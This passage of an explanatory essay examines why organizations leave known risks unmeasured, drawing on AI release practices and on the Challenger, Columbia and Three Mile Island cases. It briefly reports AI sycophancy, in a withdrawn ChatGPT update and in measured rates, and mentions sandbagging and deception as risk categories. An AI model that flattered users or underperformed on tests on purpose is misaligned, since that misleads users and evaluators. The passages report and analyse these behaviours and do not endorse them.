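# Why organizations leave known risks unmeasured until an incident forces them to measure

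## Known risks, evaluations and release criteria

Organizations that build aircraft, reactors, medicines or software test their products before release, but they do not test for every danger their staff know about. A recognized risk is a danger that some people in an organization have noticed and discussed, whether or not anyone has measured it. An evaluation is a repeatable test whose result people can compare between versions of a product or against a limit. A release criterion is a stated result or judgment that an organization must reach before it launches, approves or uses a product. Software companies also call this a launch-blocking test. Organizations have no evaluation for some recognized risks, and they run some evaluations that do not affect release. They often discover these gaps only after something has gone wrong. Examples include the loss of two space shuttles and a ChatGPT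 update that OpenAI withdrew within days in April 2025 because it flattered users.

International standards describe how an organization should manage risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) summarizes the sequence: the organization decides in advance how much risk it will accept, identifies the risks, estimates their likelihood and severity, compares the estimate with the limit, and releases the product only once the risk is acceptable. In the Harvard Business Review, Michael Watkins and Max Bazerman examined foreseeable disasters that leaders failed to prevent. According to West's summary in *Best In Brief*, they argue that prevention requires recognizing a threat, prioritizing it and mobilizing against it. Their book on the subject traces the failure to act on known dangers to cognitive, organizational and political causes (contents listed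 in the EconBiz library catalogue).

Dividing the process further, into four steps, makes it easier to see where the response to a particular risk stalled. Somebody notices the risk, somebody reports it, somebody measures it, and somebody with authority makes the result a condition of release.

### The four steps

Suppose a repair technician at an electric kettle company sees three kettles in one month with scorched bases, all from towns with hard water. She suspects that limescale on the temperature sensor delays the automatic switch-off, but she has no other evidence. She can repair the kettles and mention the pattern to colleagues, but she has no say over the design, and if she changes jobs, the suspicion leaves with her.

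A customer files a dated defect report with photographs. A quality manager searches the returns for similar cases and finds eleven. He can order a test, or he can rank the report below forty others that arrived the same week. If the warranty department books the report as a refund, however, the design engineers never see it.

The manager orders a test in which a laboratory coats the sensors of 200 kettles with scale and boils the kettles dry. In 12 of them, the power stays on for more than 30 seconds. The same test on 200 kettles of the previous model produces 2 failures. Knowing these failure rates, 6% and 1%, engineers can check whether a different sensor helps. But nobody in the laboratory can stop a shipment, and the product manager may regret the result and still ship the kettles.

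In the last step, the head of safety sets a rule that no new model ships unless the laboratory can show a failure rate below 1%. Anyone who wants to ship a kettle that fails this test must now repair the design or persuade a named person to waive the rule. The number of kettles the laboratory must test rises steeply as the limit tightens. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n kettles all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below 1%, the laboratory needs 299 kettles in a row to pass. For a limit of 0.1%, it needs 2,995.

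Real cases do not always follow this order. An organization can adopt a release criterion before it has a good measure, by requiring a judgment instead of a number. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI committed to blocking launches over a model's behavior based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals". But a release criterion does require authority over the launch. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at technology companies. Some had introduced release reviews that product teams could ignore at first, and one remembered "banging on virtual doors" to get anyone to attend. The reviews became compulsory once leadership backed them.

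Hindsight makes it hard to tell whether a risk was known, because after a fire almost any defect looks obvious. The safest evidence is therefore a record that predates the incident, such as a memo, a ticket, a complaint or the minutes of a meeting. If nobody at the kettle company had connected limescale with the switch before a kitchen burned, the risk was unforeseen, and the remedy would be a wider search for hazards. Some cases fall in between, as when an engineer once wrote that "sensors can fail" but did not identify this particular defect.

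### Tracking a result and blocking a launch

A risk can be measured without being evaluated in the sense used here. The programmer Simon Willison, on his weblog, quotes research from the AI company Anthropic on sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. Willison reports that an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. These figures show where the problem lies at one moment. An evaluation would require running the same classifier on comparable conversations with each new version, and a release criterion would also require deciding what percentage is too high. OpenAI was researching users' emotional reliance in the spring of 2025, but by its own account that work was not yet part of its release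 process.

A company may run a safety test before every launch even if a bad result can't block the launch. OpenAI described two kinds of safety test in the same document. Those that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. Tests for hallucination (confident false statements) and deception served more to "track overall progress rather than block a launch directly". Both kinds produce a score, and an outsider could not tell from the scores alone which tests could block a launch. What happens after a bad score depends on whether anyone had written down a limit beforehand and who was free to overrule it.

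OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on the most severe risks, lists "Tracked Categories" of risk that can block a deployment. OpenAI measures these risks at each deployment the policy covers, and it undertakes not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A separate list of "Research Categories" covers dangers that the company recognizes but does not yet treat this way, including sandbagging, where a model performs differently on a test than it would in real use. Measurability is one of five conditions for a place on the tracked list, so a plausible and severe harm can stay off it because nobody has a good test.

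Older industries often set limits as probabilities of harm. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. AI companies mostly set thresholds on what a model can do, a proxy for risk that leaves out much about who will use the model and how. Some companies won't release a model that crosses a threshold, while others require further safeguards. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a recent result that met a threshold. After internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in a forthcoming model.

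How firmly a criterion blocks a release depends on who can set it aside. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) read OpenAI's policy clause by clause and found that the chief executive may reject the internal safety group's recommendations, subject to oversight by a board committee. They concluded that the policy requests evaluations but does not require any. Because they studied only the text, their findings cover what the company could do under the policy and not what it does in practice.

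Release criteria can also weaken over time. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had earlier said it would release no model above "medium" risk. Under its revised policy, it would consider releasing a "high risk" model with suitable precautions, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released something similar. The revision also removed the risk of AI persuasion from the framework, and OpenAI would instead handle it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. According to OpenAI (2026), the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks in May 2026.

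### Rival explanations

Organizations may leave a known risk unmeasured for any of six reasons, and more than one may apply in a given case.

In the mildest case, people accept a risk out of habit. A warning sign appears, nothing bad follows, and the sign looks normal the next time. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalization of deviance. It happens more easily when the baseline moves. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" effect when AI developers judge a new model only by how much risk it adds to what already exists. Similarly, a kettle maker that allowed each model's failure rate to be one percentage point higher than the last could go from 1% failures to 6% in five launches without breaking its rule.

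Decision-makers may also never hear about a risk because the people who know about it work in a different department, even though nobody has hidden anything. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) conducted 25 interviews for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, mostly with ethics staff at technology companies. One interviewee had three bosses during a three-month internship and could not find out which projects others had already tried. In other cases, staff have something to report but judge it unsafe to do so. Another interviewee said that pushing loudly for more brakes was "a risky thing to do".

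One explanation is strategic ignorance, in which managers deliberately avoid or stop an inquiry because its result would create duties, costs or liability. Schedule pressure can also leave risks unmeasured, even when nobody wants to avoid the result. Product teams in the study by Ali and colleagues were often friendly to the ethics staff but had a launch date to meet, and many consulted those staff only after the model was trained.

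Finally, a valid measure may not exist. Engineers offered tools for testing fairness asked whether the threshold was 80% or 85%, and often no one had an answer. Ziosi and colleagues cite discrimination as a harm that is hard to estimate clearly, and loss of control over AI systems as one with no relevant historical data.

Interviews alone cannot settle which explanation matters most. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people, but many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, so the sample provides little evidence of how common each obstacle is. One director at a large company said that ethical problems rarely surfaced there because the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly criticized the part of the company he was describing for racial bias in its algorithms. Habit, poor communication and avoidance could explain his answer about equally well. Documents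 from before an incident can better distinguish between these explanations.

| Explanation | Records that would support it | Records that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance by habit | Earlier warnings, each with a written reason for carrying on; limits that loosen over time | The first warning caused alarm |
| Knowledge that does not travel | A report in one department and no trace of it in the decision-makers' papers | Decision-makers discussed the report |
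| Staff silence | Private messages in which people say they are holding back; earlier objectors who suffered for it | Staff objected openly and repeatedly |
| Deliberate avoidance | Someone proposed a test and a manager or lawyer stopped it because of what it might show | Managers paid for the test and circulated the result |
| Schedule pressure | A planned test that shrank or vanished as the launch date approached | Nobody ran the test in quiet periods either |
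| No valid measure | Failed attempts and real disputes about method | A usable test appeared soon after the incident, using methods that already existed |

If a test appears soon after an incident, that suggests the organization could have built it earlier, but the incident may also have brought money, attention and new examples to test on. Missing documents are even harder to interpret. They may mean that people kept quiet, that managers preferred not to know, or that nobody gave the risk much thought.

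### When not measuring is reasonable

Some risks go unmeasured for good reasons, the most obvious being cost. Estimates vary widely. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents that help with everyday tasks, took about 1,000 runs per agent and reports fees of roughly $1,500 for seven agents. The prices and volumes it lists give a total closer to $2,400, which is still a small sum for a company. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that a single well-known coding benchmark costs thousands of dollars to run on some models, and that newer tests of agents are becoming prohibitively expensive for academic groups. Continuous checks are more expensive still. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that automated monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors.

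Fees are usually the smaller part of the cost of an evaluation. The organization also has to design the test and show that it predicts real harm. Ziosi and colleagues point out that realistic tests may need large numbers of qualified participants, which makes them slow and expensive. The few specialists who can do this work are in demand everywhere. Ethics teams in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues prioritized heavily used products, easy fixes and crises. Some put off building reusable tests because urgent problems took up their time, which helps explain how a known risk that is not causing urgent problems can go unmeasured for years without anyone deciding that it should.

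No one can test for every risk, so a shorter list can be the right choice if the people who draw it up choose well. The MIT AI Risk Repository lists more than 1,600 risks in 24 categories. Coggins and colleagues compared OpenAI's framework with this catalogue and found that the framework gave low priority to evaluating risks in 21 of the 24 categories. However, the framework covers only the gravest harms, and OpenAI runs other safety tests outside it.

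Most worries also come to nothing. Drug regulators have unusually good figures on this because they log every hint that a medicine may be causing harm. In 2024 the European Medicines Agency reviewed 1,254 of these potential signals and its safety committee went on to assess 71, about one in eighteen, according to Japan's National Institute of Health Sciences (NIHS). The trade publication Citeline counts some 26,000 potential signals in the committee's first six years, from 2012, and 453 recommendations, just over half of them for changes to a drug's labelling. The agency's staff gave every signal a brief first review and kept the more intensive work for the few that passed it.

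The kettle company can reason in the same way. If one worry in fifty is real, and a real defect left alone costs the company €1 million, then even a test that never misses is worth at most €20,000 to it. This figure is only as reliable as the two guesses behind it, and it leaves out the losses of the family whose kitchen burns. Still, a manager who declines the test on these grounds has made a decision that others can examine. They can see who made the estimate, dispute it, and reopen the question when the next kettle scorches.

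## The Challenger and Columbia space shuttles

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, known as the Rogers Commission, traced the loss to a joint in the right-hand booster rocket, where rubber seals failed to hold back hot gas. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had known since 1981 that gas was damaging these seals, and had worked out how much damage a seal could take. But they had never set a minimum temperature for the joint. On the morning of the launch it was about 31°F, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight.

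Few accidents are so fully documented. The Commission could demand every NASA document about the boosters, and *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes an archive of more than 122,000 pages. Most of what follows comes from documents people wrote before the accident.

### The booster joint

Thiokol made each booster in segments that crews stacked at the launch site, so engineers called the connections between segments field joints. In each joint, the rim of one steel case slotted into a U-shaped groove in the next. Two O-rings, rubber loops about a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the booster inside it, one behind the other, and a layer of putty shielded them from the burning fuel.

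At ignition, pressure drove the putty toward the O-rings and compressed the air in between. This air was supposed to push the primary ring into the gap between the metal parts. If the primary ring failed, the secondary ring was supposed to seal the joint in the same way. Thiokol expected the secondary ring to work during the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, but to have only a slight chance of working after 330 milliseconds.

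The short deadline came from a flaw that engineers discovered in 1977. Thiokol had calculated that pressure would squeeze the joint shut. When its engineers filled a case with pressurized water, the metal parts bent away from each other by as much as 0.052 inches. Thiokol doubted that this "joint rotation" would cause serious trouble and scheduled no further tests. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, disagreed. He wrote that October that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He also drafted memos in 1978 and 1979 in which his branch chief warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". The Rogers Commission found no reply to either memo.

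In May 1980, before the shuttle first flew, a committee reviewing the whole vehicle also recommended full-scale tests of the field joint, including motor firings with the propellant at temperatures from 40 to 90°F. NASA replied that the tests it had completed or scheduled were sufficient.

### A limit for erosion

NASA rated each shuttle part by what would happen if it failed. In 1980 it rated the booster joint "Criticality 1R", meaning that a failure could destroy the vehicle but that the joint had a backup, the secondary ring. Two years later, after more tests, managers at Marshall accepted that this ring might not seal once the joint had rotated, and they removed the "R". Program rules required a backup, so NASA had to change the joint or waive the rule. Michael Weeks signed a waiver at headquarters in March 1983, a week before the next launch. He recalled that people in the program considered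 the booster "one of the least worrisome things we had". Several managers still believed that the secondary ring would nearly always work, and some documents kept the old rating for years.

After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that hot gas had eroded a primary O-ring by 0.053 inches. The designers had not expected gas to touch the O-rings at all. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center did not give the problem a tracking number, and nobody raised it at the readiness review for the next flight.

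Gas damaged two more joints in February 1984, and this time Thiokol filed a problem report. The company's engineers calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches cut away still sealed at about three times the pressure of a firing motor. NASA therefore classed the erosion in its tracking record as "not a constraint to future launches".

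NASA now had a measurement and a limit, and it used both to decide whether to fly. The margin was only about 5%. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, later described it as a factor of two and a half, but he was comparing the worst erosion found in a field joint (0.053 inches) with a deeper cut that a ring had survived in a later test (0.125 inches). Both comparisons applied to a ring that had already moved into place, so neither could show whether a ring would get there in time.

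The leak checks contributed to the O-ring erosion. To find faulty rings, crews pumped air into the space between the two O-rings. At low pressure the putty could hold the air back and hide a leak, so NASA raised the pressure from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. Air at the higher pressure blew holes in the putty, which focused hot gas onto the rings. The Commission's table lists field-joint damage on one of the first nine flights. The next fifteen flights all had the higher-pressure test, and six of them had field-joint damage. Mulloy and Thiokol's Brian Russell testified that they had understood this side effect of the test.

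### Cold seals

In January 1985, a shuttle took off after a record cold spell in Florida, with its O-rings at 53°F. In two field joints, gas blew past the primary rings before the rings sealed, leaving soot in the grease behind them. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol who inspected the joints, remembered the grease as "jet black". He compared sealing a joint with cold rubber to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

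Thiokol reported to Marshall that cold had made the leak more likely and that the next flight might suffer the same damage. It called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable". An 18-page analysis with a warning about temperature went to a mid-level review. Less than two weeks later, the top review at headquarters got a single page on the matter, with no mention of temperature.

Thiokol's engineers then ran a bench test to measure how cold affected the O-rings. They compressed a piece of O-ring between two metal plates and moved the plates apart about as far and as fast as a real joint would open. The crucial period after ignition lasted about 0.6 seconds. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact with the metal, and at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

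The test was simple and repeatable, and Thiokol had the results almost eight months before the accident, but nobody used them to set a minimum launch temperature. One difficulty was that the rubber had also responded too slowly at 75°F, an ordinary temperature for a Florida launch. Taken literally, this meant the backup ring was unreliable even in mild weather. That was a reason to redesign the joint, but it suggested no obvious minimum temperature.

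Worse damage soon turned up in another joint, at the booster's nozzle. In June 1985, inspectors found that a primary ring had never sealed during an April flight. Gas had eroded 0.171 inches of it, almost twice the calculated maximum, and had begun eroding the secondary ring. On July 31, Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering. He warned that if the same thing happened in a field joint, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, and failure would mean "loss of human life". He asked for a team dedicated to the problem. Thiokol formed one, but in October another engineer, Robert Ebeling, opened a progress report with "HELP!" and complained that only eight to ten engineers supported the work.

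Mulloy responded to the nozzle damage by imposing a launch constraint, which meant the problem had to be resolved or explained before each flight. He then waived the constraint six times in a row. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked why he had not also imposed one on the field joints, since the same kind of analysis had just proved wrong at the nozzle. Mulloy answered that a weak leak check had probably hidden a faulty ring at the nozzle, and that the field joints already had the stronger check.

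NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the program's senior managers, who apparently never learned of this one. In December 1985, Thiokol asked to close the O-ring problem in the tracking system while its team was still looking for a solution. Russell, who had written the request, told the Commission why: "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy rejected the idea, but staff at Marshall entered the closure by mistake on January 23, so the tracking system no longer listed an open constraint five days before the launch.

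### The night before the launch

Forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time on January 28. The evening before, Thiokol's engineers in Utah held a teleconference with NASA managers at Marshall and at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. The Rogers Commission later questioned many of the participants, and their accounts agree on most of the sequence of events.

Boisjoly and his colleagues explained that cold O-rings would seal more slowly. Lund then presented their recommendation to wait until the O-rings were at least 53°F, as warm as on the coldest previous flight. The NASA managers were not convinced. One participant pointed out that gas had also leaked past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F. When asked to quantify the danger, Boisjoly said he couldn't, and that he knew only that the conditions were "away from goodness". George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was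 appalled by the reasoning but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

Mulloy later recalled objecting that there were no launch criteria for joint temperature, that the shuttle had flown successfully 24 times under the existing criteria, and that Thiokol was proposing a new criterion on the eve of a launch. He added that with a limit of 53°F, NASA might have to wait until April to launch.

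Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through the evidence again, with sketches and photographs, until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager in the room, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision. Around 11 p.m., Thiokol told NASA that it recommended launching. One of its reasons was that a ring could survive three times as much erosion as anyone had yet seen, although the question had been about cold.

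Lund said afterwards that the usual burden of proof had been reversed without him noticing. Normally Thiokol had to convince Marshall that the booster was ready. That night, he testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Nobody could prove that a joint would fail, and the physicist Richard Feynman remarked at the hearing that five of them did not fail even during the launch.

NASA had temperature limits for the booster. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at Kennedy, argued that the motor was qualified only for 40 to 90°F. Mulloy replied that this range applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald thought this absurd, because the large mass of propellant would stay warm through hours of extreme cold while the joints froze.

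| Condition | Reading before launch | Rule for launching |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion of a field-joint O-ring | 0.053 inches at worst on earlier flights | Acceptable if the calculated maximum was below a depth that a ring had survived |
| Average propellant temperature | 55°F | 40 to 90°F |
| Weather where ships recover the boosters | Outside the limits | Advisory limits that managers had to discuss |
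| Temperature of the field joints | Expected to be far below 53°F | None |
| Surface temperature of the boosters | About 8°F near the bottom of the right one | None |

These rules also influenced which problems managers reported. At about 11:30 p.m., Mulloy and his superior telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle program, because NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes in bad weather at sea. They didn't mention the O-rings. Mulloy told the Commission that no launch criterion had been violated, so he considered the matter settled at his own level. The next morning, an ice inspection team measured the surface temperature of the boosters but did not pass on the readings, because no criterion covered them. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known of such a limit.

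### What the flight record could show

During the teleconference, managers compared temperatures only among flights with damaged seals. Seven flights had damage in a field joint, at temperatures from 53 to 75°F, and the damage seemed to have little to do with the cold. This comparison left out the most useful evidence, how often seals came back undamaged at each temperature. When the Commission added the other flights, it found damage on all four launches at 63°F or below, and on only three of twenty at 66°F or above.

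Of the 23 flights whose boosters were recovered, seven had damage, including the four coldest. If temperature had made no difference, the probability of all four being damaged would have been about 1 in 253. All four also had the stronger leak check, which might have explained the damage. But among the fifteen flights with that check, damage appeared on all four cold launches and two of the eleven warmer ones, and the corresponding probability is 1 in 91. These figures slightly overstate the case because people divided the flights into "cold" and "warm" after seeing the results.

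In 1989, the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley did the analysis more formally. Using only the flights before Challenger, they fitted a logistic regression, a curve that relates the probability of damage to temperature. They found strong evidence that cold made damage more likely, and they estimated the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F to be at least 13%. Waiting for 60°F would have cut it to around 2%. But the exact figure at 31°F depends heavily on the shape of the curve, because that is 22 degrees colder than any earlier flight. Even with a 13% risk, the launch would probably have succeeded, which helps explain why nobody could prove that night that it would fail.

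Mulloy's 24 successful flights were weaker evidence than they seemed. In the formula used for the kettles, (1 − p)²⁴ falls to 5% when the failure rate p is 11.7%, so at 95% confidence the flights ruled out only failure rates above about 12%, or one flight in eight or nine. If the true rate had been one in 25, NASA would still have had a 38% chance of reaching its 25th launch without a loss.

Counting joints instead of flights gives the same upper limit on the risk per flight. Each flight used six field joints, so 144 joints had held, which gives an upper limit of 2.1% per joint. For six joints, that is again 11.7% per flight. The calculation also assumes that all flights took place under similar conditions. NASA had flown only once at 53°F and never below that, so it had no previous successes comparable to a launch at 31°F.

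### Vaughan's three-part explanation

When Vaughan began her research, she expected to find that managers had broken rules to stay on schedule. Instead, she developed a three-part explanation of why so many trained people kept flying the shuttle, which she called the normalization of deviance. Commentators now also apply the term to AI companies.

The first is the culture of the work group, the managers and engineers who dealt with the boosters from day to day. Vaughan reconstructed their decisions in order and found that the group repeatedly noticed unexpected damage, treated it as a possible danger, analyzed it and then reclassified it as an acceptable risk. Once a flight with such damage had returned safely, it became a precedent for the next. *System Effects* describes how the warnings appeared at the time. Sometimes one flight had damage and the next had none, which suggested that a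 repair had worked. Some incidents looked like freak events, while others happened so often that they seemed to be part of how the machine behaved.

Vaughan calls the second part the culture of production. The White House and Congress had cut the shuttle's budget, and NASA had promised frequent, economical flights to keep its funding. Vaughan argues that engineers found these pressures normal, since their profession trains them to work within limits of cost and time. NASA did halt flights for obvious dangers such as a cracked fuel duct, but it would not spend months investigating an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. One booster manager told her, "On the joints, we were just eroding O-rings." He said he had spent far more time on parachutes, because losing one meant losing an expensive booster.

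Structural secrecy, the third part, explains why nobody outside the group intervened. Senior managers and safety staff knew about the erosion but relied on the booster engineers to interpret it. Arguments that filled a day at the lowest review shrank to two pages and ten minutes at the highest. Shortening them removed doubts and contradictory data without anyone having to hide them. NASA's own safety staff could not run independent tests, and outside inspectors came only at intervals.

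Vaughan's theory of normalization explains the treatment of erosion very well, but it explains the treatment of temperature less completely. Normalization can explain why people stopped being alarmed by damage they had often seen, but a temperature of 31°F was new to everyone. Vaughan argues that the group handled the cold as it had handled earlier surprises, by checking it against the existing case for flying. Thiokol's final recommendation supports her argument because it included the erosion margin.

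### Mistake or misconduct

The rival explanation is that managers knowingly risked lives to keep to the schedule. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarizes the Commission's conclusion that managers "had known (or should have known)" about the hazard and failed to act on it or tell their superiors. The Commission also concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position to please a major customer. Feynman compared the repeated launches to Russian roulette, in which each survival makes the next shot look safer.

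Vaughan objects that the people involved were following NASA's procedures. The Commission took a waiver to mean that Mulloy had ignored a rule, but at NASA a waiver was a signed document recording an exception made after an extra review. The phrase "acceptable risk", which shocked Feynman, appeared in the paperwork for parts throughout the shuttle. NASA had adopted it before the first flight to describe the danger that remained after engineers had done their work. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had concluded in their own earlier analyses that the joint was safe to fly. NASA also delayed launches often, and booster engineers had once obtained a two-month delay.

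Some of the documents fit Vaughan's account less well. The rules required Marshall to report the launch constraint to the senior program level, but it did not, and Challenger flew without a recorded waiver. Vaughan also treats Boisjoly's warning of a "catastrophe" as routine language, because NASA used the word as a label for more than 700 parts. But in the same memo he wrote of his "honest and very real fear", a phrase that no tracking system used as a category. She also faults the Commission for reporting that Ray had called the design unacceptable in 1977, when he had written only that "no change" was unacceptable. But the Commission's chapter on the joint's history reports his words correctly, and the 1979 memo he drafted called Thiokol's defense of the design "completely unacceptable".

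Both explanations include pressure to launch, but they differ over whether the managers believed that the joint might well fail. No document shows that they did, and Mulloy's testimony is consistent with his having trusted the safety margin. This clears the managers of knowingly gambling, but not of carelessness, since they had heard the objections and demanded a standard of proof that nobody could meet. When Vaughan sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed, only Boisjoly objected to her interpretation, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets."

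Hindsight affects both accounts. Investigators who know that an O-ring failed will search for memos about O-rings, and every warning they find will seem more important than it did at the time, among hundreds of other concerns. Vaughan found an example in the Commission's choice of witnesses. Fifteen working engineers took part in the teleconference, and the Commission called only the seven who opposed the launch. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the Utah room spoke in favor of launching, so the others must have been elsewhere or kept quiet.

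The charge of hindsight is weaker for temperature. Thiokol linked cold to leaking seals in February 1985, had bench results by June and asked for a temperature limit the night before the launch. All the flights in the Commission's comparison had already taken place by then. Hindsight can still distort our judgment of how much importance a reasonable manager would have given this evidence. Judging that fairly requires knowing how many other critical parts had test results as bad as these, and neither the Commission nor Vaughan gives that count.

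### Columbia

After the Challenger accident in 1986, NASA transferred some of the managers responsible, and others retired early. If the fault had lain mainly with a few managers, replacing them should have solved much of the problem. Among the many other reforms Vaughan lists, NASA reviewed its critical parts, tracked anomalies over time, admitted engineers to every level of the readiness reviews and gave astronauts a say in the final decision to launch. The Commission had also asked for a safety office with its own funding and authority over safety staff throughout the agency. NASA created the office, but each space center kept its own safety organization, paid for by the activities it was meant to oversee.

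NASA also allowed outsiders to study particular hazards. In 1988 it invited a researcher to analyze parts of the shuttle, and the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) includes her account. The head of mission safety and several astronauts told her they worried about the tiles that protected the shuttle from the heat of re-entry, so she modeled the risk that tiles would fail. A closely related danger later destroyed Columbia.

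On January 16, 2003, about 82 seconds after Columbia's launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. On February 1, hot gas entered the wing during re-entry, and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven crew members. NASA had completed 87 flights in a row since Challenger. That record could rule out only a failure rate above 3.4%, by the same arithmetic as before.

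The original design requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris that could damage the shuttle. Foam fell off on most flights anyway, and because the shuttles returned with repairable dents, engineers came to treat the foam loss as a maintenance issue. In October 2002, foam from the same area of the tank struck a booster. Managers did not classify the event as an in-flight anomaly and approved the next launch. Even after the accident, program manager Ron Dittemore doubted that foam could have been the cause. "We were comfortable with it," he said at a press conference.

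Columbia's crew spent 16 days in space, so NASA had time to investigate the impact. Engineers estimated the damage with Crater, a program calibrated on pieces of foam hundreds of times smaller than the one that hit the wing. It predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, but the analysts discounted this because Crater had tended to overestimate damage in the past. Engineers also tried three times to get pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes. Managers turned down or canceled the requests, partly because nobody had shown that the pictures were necessary. Showing that would have required evidence of serious damage, which the engineers hoped to get from the pictures. After the accident, investigators fired a block of foam at a section of wing and made a hole about 16 inches across.

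The refusal resembles strategic ignorance, but the managers seem to have sincerely believed that foam was harmless and that pictures would waste time. The night before Challenger's launch in 1986, a contractor had formally advised against flying, whereas the clearest objections about Columbia came after takeoff and concerned the need for information.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board saw the similarities as more important. According to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, published by Space.com, the board considered NASA's culture as responsible for the accident as the foam. It blamed tight budgets, schedule pressure and the habit of treating an experimental vehicle as a routine one. The board's support for Vaughan's theory was not independent, because by her own account she testified before the board, joined its staff and wrote a chapter of its report. The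 stronger evidence for her theory is that different managers, working under revised procedures, again took safe landings as proof that a known defect was harmless.

The board made 29 recommendations, 15 of them conditions for flying again, as Graham Warwick reported for Flight International. The board had no confidence that "renewed post-accident vigilance" alone would keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years. NASA redesigned the part of the tank that had shed the foam, set limits on the size of debris and added cameras to film each launch. Crews began inspecting the heat shield in orbit on every mission, so engineers no longer had to justify a request for pictures.

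On the first flight under the new rules, in July 2005, a large piece of foam broke off a different part of the tank. The foam missed the shuttle, but NASA suspended flights for almost a year. Before the next launch, NASA's chief engineer and head of safety both declined to approve the flight because of the remaining foam risk. This time the objections reached the person with the authority to stop the launch, NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin. He overruled them, reasoning that the crew could take shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged.

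## Three Mile Island and the counting of near misses

NASA's administrator heard the objections he overruled in 2006, but reactor operators never received the advice of two engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, a nuclear reactor manufacturer, who warned of an accident more than a year before it happened. On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake 18 months earlier, after the same kind of valve stuck, but their reactor was not damaged.

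The Davis-Besse incident was a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of luck or a last line of defense. After Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began to calculate how close such events had come to disaster.

### A misleading water level

At both plants, the water that cooled the reactor core was under enough pressure to stay liquid at about 600°F. A tank called the pressurizer controlled the pressure with a cushion of steam above the water. If the pressure climbed too high, a relief valve at the top of the tank opened briefly to let steam out.

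No gauge showed how much water covered the core. Operators relied on the water level in the pressurizer, which normally rises and falls with the amount of water in the whole system. But when the pressurizer leaks at the top, the pressure drops, water elsewhere in the system boils, and the steam pushes water up into the pressurizer. The gauge then reads high while the reactor is losing water. Operators had also learned in training never to let the pressurizer fill up, because without its steam cushion the pressure can jump and damage the pipes.

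On September 24, 1977, the relief valve at Davis-Besse opened nine times in quick succession and then stuck open. Emergency pumps began forcing water into the system. The operators saw the water level in the pressurizer rising and stopped the pumps, although the pressure was still low. About 20 minutes after the valve stuck, they closed a backup valve and ended the leak. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, so its core gave off little heat.

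### The memos by Kelly and Dunn

On November 1, 1977, Joseph Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, wrote to seven colleagues that the company might be giving its customers too little guidance. Operators at Davis-Besse had interfered with the emergency pumps twice that fall. Kelly proposed that operators leave the pumps running until the water level and pressure were both rising and the pressure had reached at least 1,600 pounds per square inch.

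Frank Walters, who worked in customer service, replied that the operators had done what their training taught them. That training was based on the assumption that pressure and water level would move together during a leak, which the incident had just disproved. But Walters also had a reasonable concern that Kelly's rule would fill the whole system with water.

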